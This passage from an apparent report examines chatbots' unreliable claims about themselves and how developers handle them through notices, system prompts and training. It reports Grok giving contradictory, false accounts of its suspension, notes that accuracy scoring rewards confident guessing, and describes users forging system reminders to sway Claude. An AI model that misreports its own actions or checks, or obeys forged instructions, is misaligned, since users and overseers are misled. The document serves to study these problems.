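| OpenAI | Covered | Omitted; the family guide overstates what models can explain | Warns of invented references and tells users to open links |
| Google | Omitted | Partly covered: how Gemini works, but not why it gave a particular answer | Warns that Gemini can misdescribe how it cites sources |
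| Anthropic | Omitted | Omitted | Warns of dead links and invented quotes; tells users to check sources |
| Microsoft | Omitted for text | Omitted | Warns that Copilot may misrepresent real sources |
| xAI | Omitted | Omitted | General warning only |

Even the entries under "Citations" mostly just tell users that references can be wrong, which the student already suspects if she is asking, "Are these references real?" She needs to know that asking the chatbot won't verify them unless it runs a search. None of the companies says this that plainly. OpenAI's article does explain that users can tell whether ChatGPT has searched by looking for the search icon in the input bar or for web sources in the response. This is better than stating flatly that ChatGPT can or can't go online, because it stays true whichever setting the user has chosen.

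### A page to look up or a line in view

A help page has room for exact statements and exceptions, but people usually look for it only if something seems wrong. The teacher who believes the chatbot searched its past work has no reason to visit the help centre. Moving the authorship warning into a general article probably makes it harder to find, since the old title was almost exactly the question she would have typed.

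A user sees a permanent on-screen notice without having to look for it. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes the one beneath Gemini conversations: "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." But a user can accept that Gemini makes mistakes and still believe that it keeps a record of everything it wrote. The notice also doesn't explain how to double-check, and the easiest way is to ask Gemini again.

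Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of advice for designers, presents Gemini's disclaimer as an example of this guideline. The disclaimer is a weak example because it doesn't state how often Gemini is wrong or on which questions. The page's more useful advice is to test measures against over-reliance with the system's actual users, because such measures can backfire.

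A notice with the same wording under every answer can make a user rely less on all answers, including good ones, or prompt her to check them, but it can't help her tell which are right. This matters less for a notice about authorship. With most models, the right response to "Yes, I wrote this essay" is to disregard it, whoever wrote the essay. A notice that led teachers to do so would be useful even if it didn't help them tell true answers from false ones.

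A blanket warning can also be too broad to believe. In April 2026, Android Authority reported that Copilot's terms of use called it "for entertainment purposes only" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. Yet Microsoft's transparency note lists drafting email, assisting with research and managing files among its uses. Someone who reads the terms and uses Copilot for those tasks has little choice but to ignore the warning.

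### A banner above the chat

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more specific warning changes what people do. It concerns *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The researchers recruited 2,800 people online and analysed the results of 2,610, having registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant spent eight turns discussing with a chatbot a dispute they had been through, such as one where they had excluded someone or made someone uncomfortable. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

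The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

- The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy warning and added that this behaviour has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

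Participants then rated the chatbot. They also rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

| Measure | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
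| Moral trust in the chatbot | No detectable change | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Perceived objectivity | No detectable change | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Perceived quality of responses | No detectable change | No detectable change | −0.14* |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
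| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the dispute | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect, though lawmakers have been considering such labels. The two explicit banners slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. With a difference of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the banner would report lower trust than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner did nothing. Neither banner reliably changed what people thought about their own dispute.

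Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but their figures support a gap less clearly than the paper's title suggests. The impact banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and participants' belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first result was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the 95% confidence intervals for the explicit banners extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small useful effect is still possible, though a large one is very unlikely.

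The researchers suggest several reasons why the banners did so little. Sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling. People may also accept that a warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them. Or they may feel that the warning has taught them how the system works, and so rely on the system more.

The first explanation doesn't apply well to chatbots' claims about themselves. A chatbot that claims to have written a pupil's essay isn't flattering the teacher, and she can dismiss its answer more easily than a flattering view of her own conduct. The second explanation applies better, because a teacher who already suspects the pupil may well think that chatbots mislead other people about authorship but are right about this essay. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether "may make mistakes" notices are similarly limited.

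### A reminder attached to the answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured reliance more directly. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to count by eye the beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers had prepared the advice so that it was good about as often as bad.

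One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed closing sentence, which began "Remember to verify this information" and included a warning that the chatbot might not know the user's full context. A third saw advice with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The last column divides the share who followed good advice by the share who followed bad advice, so a value of 1 means that people followed both equally often.

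| Advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With the reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The reminder was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio. Highlighting and withholding the answer helped people reject bad advice, but also seemed to put them off good advice. The reminder took hardly any extra time to read, whereas working out a withheld answer took much longer. The reminder also had a modest effect on confidence that no other group showed: people who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

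This evidence for disclaimers is weaker than it looks. The improvement in the ratio had a p-value of .04, which would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three measures. None of the measures significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. On the bean jars, the reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio, whether the researchers counted even a slight move towards the advice as reliance or only near-complete adoption of it.

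The difference between the tasks may matter to anyone writing a notice. People told to verify an answer to a logic question can reread the question and test the argument, but they can't see the hidden beans in a photograph of a jar. Bo and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference in results, including the longer advice on the jars, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. But if the reminder helped because people could check the answer, "please verify" suits references, which a student can look up, and does little for authorship, because rereading an essay won't reveal who wrote it.

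Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed people genuine content and content with minor or major *hallucinations* (a model's false or invented statements), with or without a warning that it might be inaccurate. The warning helped people detect the hallucinations without significantly lowering their belief in the genuine content. But they asked participants how truthful the content was, which already directs attention to errors. The warning may help less when people are focused on another task, such as finishing a term paper.

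### Seeing the same warning every day

People stop noticing a warning they see constantly, which researchers call *habituation*. Bo and colleagues caution that this could weaken a fixed disclaimer, and they expect such disclaimers to work best for new users or in short interactions. Their participants saw the reminder four times, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants saw a banner during one conversation, so neither experiment tested what happens when someone sees the same line every day for a year. If habituation works for chatbot warnings as it does for other alarms, the long-term effect is smaller than the effect measured in either experiment.

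Users would be especially likely to learn to ignore a permanent notice about a chatbot's self-knowledge before they needed it, because so few conversations call for one. If questions about the model make up 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations, the notice would be irrelevant in about 249 of every 250.

Bo and colleagues suggest working disclaimers into the conversation, or showing them only when errors are particularly likely. For a chatbot's claims about itself, the product could show a notice only when a user asks a relevant question. Software could recognise "Did you write this?" and place a fixed sentence beside the reply. It would recognise "why that one?" less reliably, and users who saw notices at the wrong moment would learn to ignore later ones. A developer could start with authorship questions, whose wording is fairly predictable, and check a sample of conversations for missed questions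 and false alarms.

Some users might also take a warning as a sign of honesty and trust the chatbot more. One respondent in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reported feeling more confident in AI-related information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This exploratory survey had only 52 participants, mostly men and highly educated, who rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. It found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared. It also relied on participants' own ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them. These are hard to take seriously because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, while the highest average for any placement was 3.40. The survey's claim that users had stopped noticing banners rests partly on a difference between 3.11 and 3.12.

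The larger experiments give little sign that warnings generally increase trust. Ibrahim and colleagues' explicit banners lowered moral trust in the chatbot. In Bo and colleagues' study, people who saw plain advice gave the highest average ratings for its accuracy and helpfulness, even though the reminder was in the chatbot's own voice, which might be expected to sound more honest. Some individuals may still react as Todkar's respondent did. A notice about a single limit could also mislead people into assuming that the chatbot's other claims about itself are sound. For example, a teacher who learns that the chatbot can't recognise its own writing might put more trust in its explanation of why it gave the essay a C.

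### What a notice about self-knowledge could look like

No published experiment appears to have tested a notice about a chatbot's claims to know things about itself. The studies above tested general reminders or warnings about flattery, so they offer only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a notice such as "this chatbot can't tell whether it wrote your text".

The closest study tested explanations without notices. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about moral scenarios, after adding omissions, contradictions and hallucinations to it. People tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with its conclusion, even when it was flawed. A confident tone reduced their scrutiny but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model. A shopper who likes the recommended laptop is therefore unlikely to examine the explanation,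 and a notice beside it would have to counter the effect of the chatbot's confident wording. Asking users about trust may also be a poor way to test a notice, because reported trust hardly changed in this study when scrutiny fell, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that it changed with no clear change in what people meant to do.

Until someone runs the missing experiment, developers have to design notices from general principles. They can reasonably name the specific claim, show the notice when the claim appears and tell the user what to do next. That advice should fit the claim, since a student can check a reference but a teacher needs evidence from outside the chatbot. For such evidence, OpenAI's educator page suggests asking students to share links to their ChatGPT conversations, though a student can leave out a conversation or use another product.

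The notices below are short enough to appear beside a reply. The last column lists changes that would make each notice false or incomplete, which a developer needs to know before publishing it.

| Claim | Possible notice | Revise it if |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I wrote this essay." | "This chatbot has no record of who wrote pasted text. Don't use its answer as evidence." | The product gains a searchable record of past outputs, or the text comes from the same conversation. |
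| "I chose this laptop for its battery life." | "These reasons may support the recommendation without having caused it." | The product can show the steps behind the recommendation, in which case the notice should link to them. |
| "All six references are real." | "The chatbot has not looked these up. Open each one before you cite it." | A search ran before the reply. |
| "I've sent the email." | "No email tool is connected, so the chatbot can't have sent this." | The user connects an email tool. |

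The product's software already has data on whether a search ran and which tools the user has connected, so it can choose the right wording of some of these notices for each reply instead of showing everyone the same compromise. The authorship notice depends on facts about the product that change less often, and a person has to keep track of them.

OpenAI's pages show how easily an outdated statement survives when it appears in more than one place. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping a single copy of each statement for every help page and notice to use, and naming a person responsible for it. That person should recheck the statement whenever the model, the tools or the stored data change, and record the date of the check separately from the page's "updated" label. Guides for parents, terms of use and marketing pages need the same check, because users may read those and never open the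 help centre.

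## Giving the chatbot facts about itself in the system prompt

Developers can change a chatbot's replies by putting facts about it in the system prompt, and those replies reach even users who never open a help page. A model can't learn much about itself from its training text, because people wrote most of that text before the model had a name. Its weights also stay the same as time passes, and they contain nothing about which features a particular user has switched on.

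Some of these facts are fixed text, and software fills in others for each conversation. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 has a placeholder that software replaces with the current date and time. The programmer Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the placeholder comes near the end, which suits caching. The product can store the model's computation for everything before the date and reuse it for other users.

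According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a message at the start of the conversation also lists the available tools and how to use each one. A chatbot can consult this list to tell a user whether it has web search. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The product then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and runs the model again.

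### Where Claude's product knowledge ends

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the prompt the company used in its web and mobile apps from 1 September. The prompt starts with the model's name and a list of Anthropic's products, followed by the sentence "Claude's product knowledge ends here". If a user asks about message limits, prices or how to do something in the app, Claude should say it doesn't know and point to the support site. Without this instruction, the model could easily give a plausible message limit based on training data about older versions.

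Anthropic also tells Claude that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages claiming to come from a different model "may be accurate". Without this information, Claude might "correct" a true statement. ChatGPT needs similar information, because when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. If a user later asked about a poem GPT-5.1 had written earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT could correctly say that it wrote the poem, but would be wrong to say that GPT-5.3 did.

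Near the end of the prompt, Anthropic separates two kinds of uncertainty. If Claude gives a URL, figure or name that it can't verify, it should say so at the time. If it has no real basis for giving one, it should say it doesn't know. For the student with six references, Claude could give the well-known paper with a warning and decline to give a page number it would have to invent.

The rule only works if the model can tell a shaky memory from an invention, and a prompt can't give it that ability. Desai and colleagues' test suggests that some models partly have it, since a model in the test recognised the writers it said it knew well. The rule is also very broad, because it covers any "fact" and Claude can verify almost nothing without search. If Claude added a caveat to every name, users would learn to skip the caveats. Elsewhere in the prompt, Anthropic asks for brief caveats but doesn't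 explain how Claude should choose which to keep.

The published prompt has no instructions for answering questions about authorship or about why Claude gave a particular answer. Anthropic does tell Claude not to speculate about the motivations of anyone "other than itself", which leaves Claude free to speculate about its own.

Anthropic may cover these questions in text it hasn't published. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt doesn't mention. The model described detailed rules for using the tool and said they came from blocks of text that the product adds for each feature that is turned on. Willison concluded that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished. He may well be right, since the model has its whole prompt as input. But his evidence is the model's own account of where the rules came from, and it could also have learned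 such rules in training.

### Two suspensions

On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of xAI's chatbot Grok, and users asked Grok why. AFP quotes a reply in which Grok blamed its own statement that Israel and the United States were "committing genocide in Gaza". NDTV (2025) reported another reply, in which Grok claimed that it "was never suspended" and that the screenshot was fake. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers.

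The reason for Grok's suspension from X remains unclear. AFP reported that there was no official explanation, while Gizmodo reported that X referred vaguely to "inappropriate posts". Amin (2025) reports in *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X* that Elon Musk called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that even Grok didn't know the reason.

The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes a better reply, in which Grok said the reason "remains unclear" because neither X nor xAI had made a statement. But the reply then repeated the Gaza explanation, citing Grok's own deleted posts as the source. Someone who saw both replies might have mistaken the repetition for confirmation.

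Anthropic used the system prompt to tell Claude Opus 5 about a suspension that happened after its training data ended. The company had released two sibling models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both on 12 June to comply with US export controls. It restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Willison (2026) quotes the notice, which includes the dates, the reason, a link to a company statement, and a statement that Claude knows of these events only from the notice. If a user asks, Claude should confirm the suspension and look for newer information if it can search.

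The notice also specifies that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". A model whose training data ended before June could easily treat a user's account of these events as a false rumour and reject it, much as Grok rejected the screenshot. The notice links only to Anthropic's own account, which is a weakness because Anthropic was involved in the episode.

Anthropic had time to write its notice, which Willison quoted more than five weeks after access returned. People began questioning Grok almost at once, but xAI could have written a useful notice without knowing the cause: "X suspended this account on 11 August 2025 and restored it soon afterwards. xAI has not given a reason. Earlier posts by this account are not evidence of the reason." That would have given Grok a basis for confirming the suspension and saying that it had no information about the cause.

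A developer also has to decide how long to keep such a notice. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the suspension, although the model's predecessor was one of those suspended. Fable 5.1's training data runs to the end of June 2026, so the model may have learned that Anthropic suspended access but not that the company restored it on July 1.

### Replies for the three kinds of question

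Sarkar proposed a standard reply for users who ask a chatbot to explain its answer. The chatbot first says that, as a language model, it cannot explain its own behaviour. It then offers to help "justify, rationalise, or evaluate" its previous response and gives arguments for and against that response. It ends with the sentence "This is not an explanation of my previous response."

The arguments are the most useful part, especially those against. Knowing that the laptop is heavy helps the shopper decide whether to buy it. Sarkar cites studies in which small prompts to reflect improved people's reading or reasoning, but he did not test this reply.

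The disclaimer is weaker. Besides being too sweeping, it could hide a cause that the chatbot is able to report. If the shop has told it to favour the shop's own brand, Sarkar's reply would leave that out. A better reply starts with the influences that the chatbot can read in its input:

> "The shop has told me to favour its own brand, which includes this laptop. It was also second on the list I received. Both may have affected my recommendation, but I can't tell how much. The battery should last through your trips, but two others on the list are lighter."

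For the teacher with the essay, the reply has to stop her from treating a guess as evidence:

> "I can't tell whether I wrote this. I have no record of what other people have written with me, and a guess from the style could be wrong, so my answer shouldn't be used as evidence. I can suggest questions to ask your pupil about how he wrote it."

The developer has to check this wording against the product's features. Claude users can switch on a feature that searches their past chats. If the teacher has switched it on, "I can't see any other conversation" would understate what the chatbot can do. But the search presumably covers only her own account, so failing to find the essay there wouldn't show what her pupil did on his.

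For citations, the prompt should tell the chatbot to do something before it replies. If search is on, it should look up each reference and report which ones it found and which passages it read. If search is off, it could reply:

> "I wrote these six references from memory and haven't looked them up. I'm fairly sure of the first. I'd check that each one is in your library's catalogue before citing it, or I can look them up if you switch on web search."

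The final offer belongs in the reply only if this user actually has a search setting.

Developers can put such replies in the prompt as examples, but the model may copy them too closely. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the same request, he got an almost identical reply that also offered an axolotl. He tried this only once and used the example's own wording, which is when copying is least surprising. Still, if the only example about authorship involves a pasted essay, the chatbot might also deny writing a letter it has just drafted, so the examples should include both situations.

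None of these replies comes with evidence that it changes how much people rely on the chatbot. The closest evidence is from Bo and colleagues, who tested a reminder to verify and got mixed results on tasks that did not involve claims about the chatbot itself. Giving reasons is also risky, because Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers. Including arguments against the recommendation might counter that effect, but someone would have to test it.

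### What the chatbot may share and what stays confidential

A chatbot's honest answer to "why did you do that?" may involve text that the user isn't supposed to see. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally defaults that context can override. A shop's instruction to keep its prompt secret therefore outranks a shopper's request to see it, unless the shop's instruction conflicts with one of OpenAI's higher rules.

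In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active if they asked. Users had reason to ask, because ChatGPT was automatically moving some sensitive conversations to a different model. The Spec requires the assistant to be open about instructions it can't fulfil, subject to a section on privileged information.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI doesn't show this text, the *hidden chain of thought*, to users or developers, though it may show them a summary. The company says it hides the text because it may contain content that breaks its rules and because competitors could benefit from it. The table lists this and other text that can affect an answer without the user knowing.

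| Text | Who writes it | Who may not see it |
|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI | Developers and users |
| Developer message | The company that built the product, such as the shop | Users |
| Hidden chain of thought | The model | Developers and users |
| Early messages in a very long ChatGPT conversation | The user and the model | The model, once the product has cut them |

The shop can't write a complete account of what affected a recommendation, because it may not know about OpenAI's system messages. The last row involves a different problem. If the product has cut the beginning of a long conversation, the model may deny writing a paragraph it wrote. The software made the cut, so it can add a note to the model's input that earlier messages are missing.

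The chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and claim messages it never generated, because developers can send the model their own text labelled as the assistant's. For example, the shop might write a greeting and place it at the start of every chat under that label. If a shopper asked who wrote the greeting, the chatbot would probably say it did.

Keeping an instruction confidential doesn't justify a chatbot falsely saying "I don't know of anything that influenced me". It can instead say "I have instructions from the shop that I can't share, and they may have affected this recommendation", which keeps the contents secret and still warns the shopper. Some shops will dislike even that much disclosure, and OpenAI's Spec only encourages other developers to be transparent about important rules, though OpenAI commits to doing so in its own consumer products.

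There can be good reasons for a chatbot to withhold details. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to state the principle behind a child-safety refusal but not which words triggered it, because naming them would teach people how to get around the rule. The user still learns the real reason for the refusal. The chatbot should say that it won't give the details, since "I can't tell" would wrongly imply that it doesn't know them.

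OpenAI's 18 August 2026 revision of the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, according to the release notes. That clarification could help when a user asks, "Why did you delete my file?" and the chatbot hasn't deleted anything. Under the 29 October 2026 version, models should be transparent about what they know and don't know, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged, so a developer's instruction still outranks a user's.

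Chatbots may be able to avoid some causal self-explanations by stating their assumptions first, as in an example from the October 2026 version. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the example, in which a user wants help comparing job offers. The model may take into account that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, but it should make that assumption visible so that the user can correct it. A chatbot could likewise tell the shopper, "I'm assuming battery life matters because you mentioned travelling," before it recommends anything. He can then correct the assumption whether or not it would have decided the recommendation.

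### Outdated facts and ignored instructions

Facts in a prompt go out of date. On 1 September 2026, the Fable 5.1 prompt listed Claude Opus 5 among Anthropic's most recent models. Desai and colleagues have since tested Opus 5.5, so that sentence is now wrong unless Anthropic has edited it. Adding "as of 1 September 2026" would have kept it true. The prompt also describes Fable 5.1 as "the most intelligent generally available model". Anthropic may mean only its own models, but Claude could repeat the claim to someone comparing companies, so advertising doesn't belong in a list of facts that a chatbot will state as its own knowledge.

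Even a current fact may not be true for every user. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a writing and coding feature, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking, but paying users could still reach it for a time through older models. Sometimes the developer doesn't know the fact the chatbot needs. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally lowered the thinking time for one setting of GPT-5.2, which it corrected on 4 February. During those weeks, the system prompt could hardly have contained the right explanation for a user who asked why the answers seemed hasty.

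Fixed statements about tools cause similar errors. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic states that Claude "has no documentation access" right after allowing it to search the documentation for one product. A user who switches on web search may also give Claude access to the public support pages. Anthropic still instructs Claude to answer "I don't know" to a question about message limits, when Claude could offer to look them up. Developers can avoid such contradictions by having software write the sentence about each tool from the setting that turns the tool on.

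Telling the model to check is often safer than telling it the answer. Anthropic tells Claude to check for uploaded files itself, because a user may mention a file but forget to attach it. The same approach would suit search. A chatbot that has to try the search tool before denying that it can go online will wrongly deny its abilities less often than one given a fixed list of things it can't do.

The model may also ignore a correct instruction. OpenAI measured compliance with its Model Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, though these figures aren't specific to self-knowledge claims. Long conversations seem to make the problem worse, since Anthropic sometimes adds a reminder to the user's message to help Claude follow its instructions.

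Users can forge such reminders by typing text that claims to come from Anthropic. A fake suspension notice could lead Claude to confirm a suspension that never happened. Anthropic tells Claude to treat tagged text in user messages with caution. A developer can reduce the risk by putting facts about the product only in system or developer messages, whose labels the software sets and users can't change.

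## Training the model to report its limits

Training can improve a model's ability to distinguish what it remembers correctly from what it has made up, which a system prompt can't do. Developers can train a model to abstain when it would probably be wrong and to describe its own behaviour accurately. Both kinds of training require questions whose answers developers can check. Such questions are much easier to write about references than about what caused the model to make a recommendation.

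Models invent references partly for a statistical reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The details of an obscure paper are much like birthdays, since its page numbers can't be worked out from its subject. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

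### Building the questions and replies

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot with no search tool to answer "Are these references real?" accurately. The developer first collects references and checks which exist. Real references can come from a library catalogue. The false ones should come from the model itself, because those are the kind users will ask about. The model will readily invent some if the developer asks for sources on obscure subjects. A failed search doesn't prove that a paper doesn't exist, so the developer should discard doubtful cases.

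Next, the developer finds out which references this particular model can judge. With search off, the developer asks the model whether each reference is real, for example 20 times per reference. The developer then groups the references by how often the model answered "yes" and checks what share of each group is real. This check is needed because a model that says "yes" to everything will be right about every real reference. If 95% of the references that always got a "yes" are real, "yes" is a reasonable reply for that group. If only 60% are real, the model should abstain.

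The developer then needs an example reply to each question. If the model's answers to a question are reliable, the reply gives the answer and adds that the chatbot hasn't looked up the reference. Otherwise, the chatbot declines to answer, for example with "I don't know whether this paper exists, and I haven't looked it up." People can write these replies, or the developer can generate many with the model and keep the accurate ones.

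The training replies have to match what the model has learned, which may differ from what the person writing them knows. If a librarian writes "yes" beside a paper the model never learned about, training on that reply teaches the model to make claims without any basis. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests a similar problem, in which training a model on new facts reduced its fabrications at first but later increased them.

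*Fine-tuning* on these examples adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen replies more likely. The model may learn a cruder rule than the developer intended, such as declining to answer whenever a question contains the word "references". To prevent this, the examples should include conversations where search is on and the right reply starts with a search.

In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies to new questions, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Whether the model learns to decline to answer therefore depends largely on how the grader scores replies that do so.

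### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining, so it scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is training it to present guesses as answers.

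They propose to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. One that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 and should answer.

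| Probability of being right | Expected score, plain accuracy | Expected score, threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

The choice of scoring rule can reverse which of two models looks better. Suppose both models can judge 60 out of 100 references with 95% accuracy and the other 40 with 55% accuracy. The first model answers every question and gets 79 right and 21 wrong. The second abstains on the difficult 40 and gets 57 right and 3 wrong. On plain accuracy, the first model wins by 79 points to 57. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first model scores 79 − 63 = 16 and the second scores 57 − 9 = 48.

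Because the threshold is part of the instructions, the same model can answer more cautiously for some users than for others. A student checking a bibliography might want a threshold of 0.9, at which a wrong answer loses 9 points, while someone looking for ideas might accept 0.5. Kalai and colleagues propose the rule mainly for tests, but developers can also use it as a training reward. Their argument is mathematical, so it doesn't show how well a real model would learn to follow the rule.

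The rule needs care when the question is about the chatbot itself. A student usually asks about several references at once, and "yes, all six are real" is less likely to be true than the same claim about any one of them. If the model is 95% sure of each reference and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are real is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, which is below the threshold. The grader should therefore score each reference separately, which also teaches the model to answer for each one separately.

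Authorship questions cause a different problem. The chatbot wrote 20 of the teacher's 100 essays, so a model that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. It scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 per essay, so the rule rewards it for denying authorship without reading the essays. The developer can avoid this by training on equal numbers of texts by the model and texts by people, where always answering "no" would score an average of −1.

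The rule also doesn't cover what the chatbot says about how it reached its answer. "I've checked, and all six are real" would get full marks if the references were real, even if the chatbot had run no search. The developer needs to score the claim about checking separately, and the product's log already shows whether that claim is true. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the need for these scoring rules because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

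### What would have changed the answer?

No log records why a model preferred one laptop to another, so researchers have instead asked models a question they can check. They ask whether the model's answer would change if they changed a particular part of the prompt, then make the change, run the model again and compare the new answer with the model's prediction.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes a test built from such questions. In one example, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in 9 out of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10, though both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would call one of a list of standard functions, but the code did so in only one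 of five samples. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

A model that always answers "no" can also do well on these questions if few edits change the answer. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much each model outperformed a simple rule that ignores the details of the question. By that measure, current models had some skill but were far from perfect.

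To train models on these questions, the researchers took about 100 public datasets and used a second model to suggest edits to the prompts. They ran the model being trained on both the original and edited prompts and recorded whether its answer changed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly predicting whether its answer would change. This raised the average score of three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, on test material not used in training. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly.

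Fine-tuning alone left their models bad at kinds of question that were missing from the examples, and reinforcement learning afterwards didn't fix this. That should worry anyone who plans to train in that order, as in the recipe for references above. Abstention training may not have the same weakness, but a developer should test it on questions worded quite differently from the training set.

The researchers checked every prediction in this study against what the model did. It is less clear how far the skill carries over to ordinary use, because the test used controlled text questions without tools, memory or a long conversation, all of which affect what a chatbot recommends to a shopper. When Zeng and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to use the self-reports for practical work, such as improving prompts, the benefits were small and depended on the task.

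### A description of chatbots in general

In the same study, a trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. This suggests that models can learn to answer questions about their own behaviour from a general understanding of how chatbots behave, without special access to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this possibility in *Strangers to Themselves*, using 12 model set-ups and nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set of tests, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back, and asked the model to predict those rates.

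The table shows how well different predictions matched the measured behaviour across all the tests. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in the pattern, and 0 means no match.

| Who predicts, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|
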